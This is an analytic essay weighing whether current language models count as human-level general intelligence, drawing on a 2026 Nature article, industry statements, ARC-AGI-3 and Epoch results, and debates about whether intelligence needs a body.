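In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that LLMs already had human-level general intelligence. In their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they object that critics demand things no person can do, since people count as generally intelligent without being experts in everything or free of mistakes. They also reject the demand for a body, pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had a working body until his early twenties, so his case, like those of people with locked-in syndrome, doesn't show that intelligence can develop without one.

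People in the industry have made similar statements. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, more modestly called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. In November, according to Mowshowitz, Mollick described Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some things and poor at others that seem no harder.

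GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The test is designed to compare how efficiently people and machines learn something new. MindStudio, which sells AI software, reports that OpenAI got this score with a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, while the older models in the comparison had played under less favourable conditions. The organisation behind the test called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it didn't prove general intelligence.

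Epoch's results don't refute Chen and colleagues, because most adults would fail Epoch's tests too. Few people can design a publishable chart or plan an AI experiment. The better objection is that an ordinary person who took a job at Epoch would remember the first month's mistakes and be much better after a year. Current models can keep notes, but they don't improve at a job in this way, and GPT-5's zero for long-term memory reflects the same weakness. The models have a strong claim to general intelligence if it means being able to do many things, but a weaker one if it means being able to become good at nearly anything through experience.

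### Scoring "it never arrives"

The answer differs across RAND's three senses of arrival. In the capability sense, AI has arrived if any system can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Going by Epoch's results, no publicly tested model can. But Alpöge used internal versions of Claude, so companies have better models than the public does, and public tests can't show what exists inside a laboratory. It is therefore still defensible to say that AI has not arrived yet. Kassan's claim that the field had produced "nothing but promises and failures" is not defensible. In mathematics, machines now solve open problems faster than people ever have.

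Ordinary organisations don't routinely give such a system the whole range of mental work, which was the test for deployment. Most employees who use AI don't use it every day, and even in programming, people still decide what to build and check much of the result. AI has clearly been deployed as a tool, but sceptics who meant human-level AI when they said it hadn't arrived are still right.

The test for transformation was whether economists could trace large shifts in output or employment to AI. The productivity and layoff figures show no such shift so far. Spending on data centres has affected economic growth, but that is an effect of building AI rather than a benefit of using it.

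### Which claims about bodies survive

The mathematics contradicts the strongest claim, that any intelligence needs a body. Finding a proof that has eluded experts for 167 years takes intelligence by any ordinary meaning of the word. Mathematics also poses a problem for the view that abstract thought grows out of physical experience. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build arithmetic on experiences like collecting objects and walking along a path. People may learn it that way, but software that has done neither has gone far beyond what people had proved.

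A defender could also reply that the models learned from people with bodies and that Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof. But that guidance can't explain OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Human mathematicians also learn from other people, and they still get credit for their own theorems.

The claim that only creatures with bodies can learn as fast as people is also somewhat weaker now. The ARC-AGI-3 score suggests that software can learn an unfamiliar game with about as little practice as a person. But the software had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and small games are much simpler than a trade. Evidence from Epoch suggests that models are still bad at learning matters of taste or judgement from examples.

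The claim that *humanlike* intelligence needs a body has held up better than the other claims about mental ability. The Turing test result is weak evidence against it. But a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet mistake its own faulty setup for a discovery doesn't have a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Nobody knows whether a body would give it one, because no robot has come close to that pattern either.
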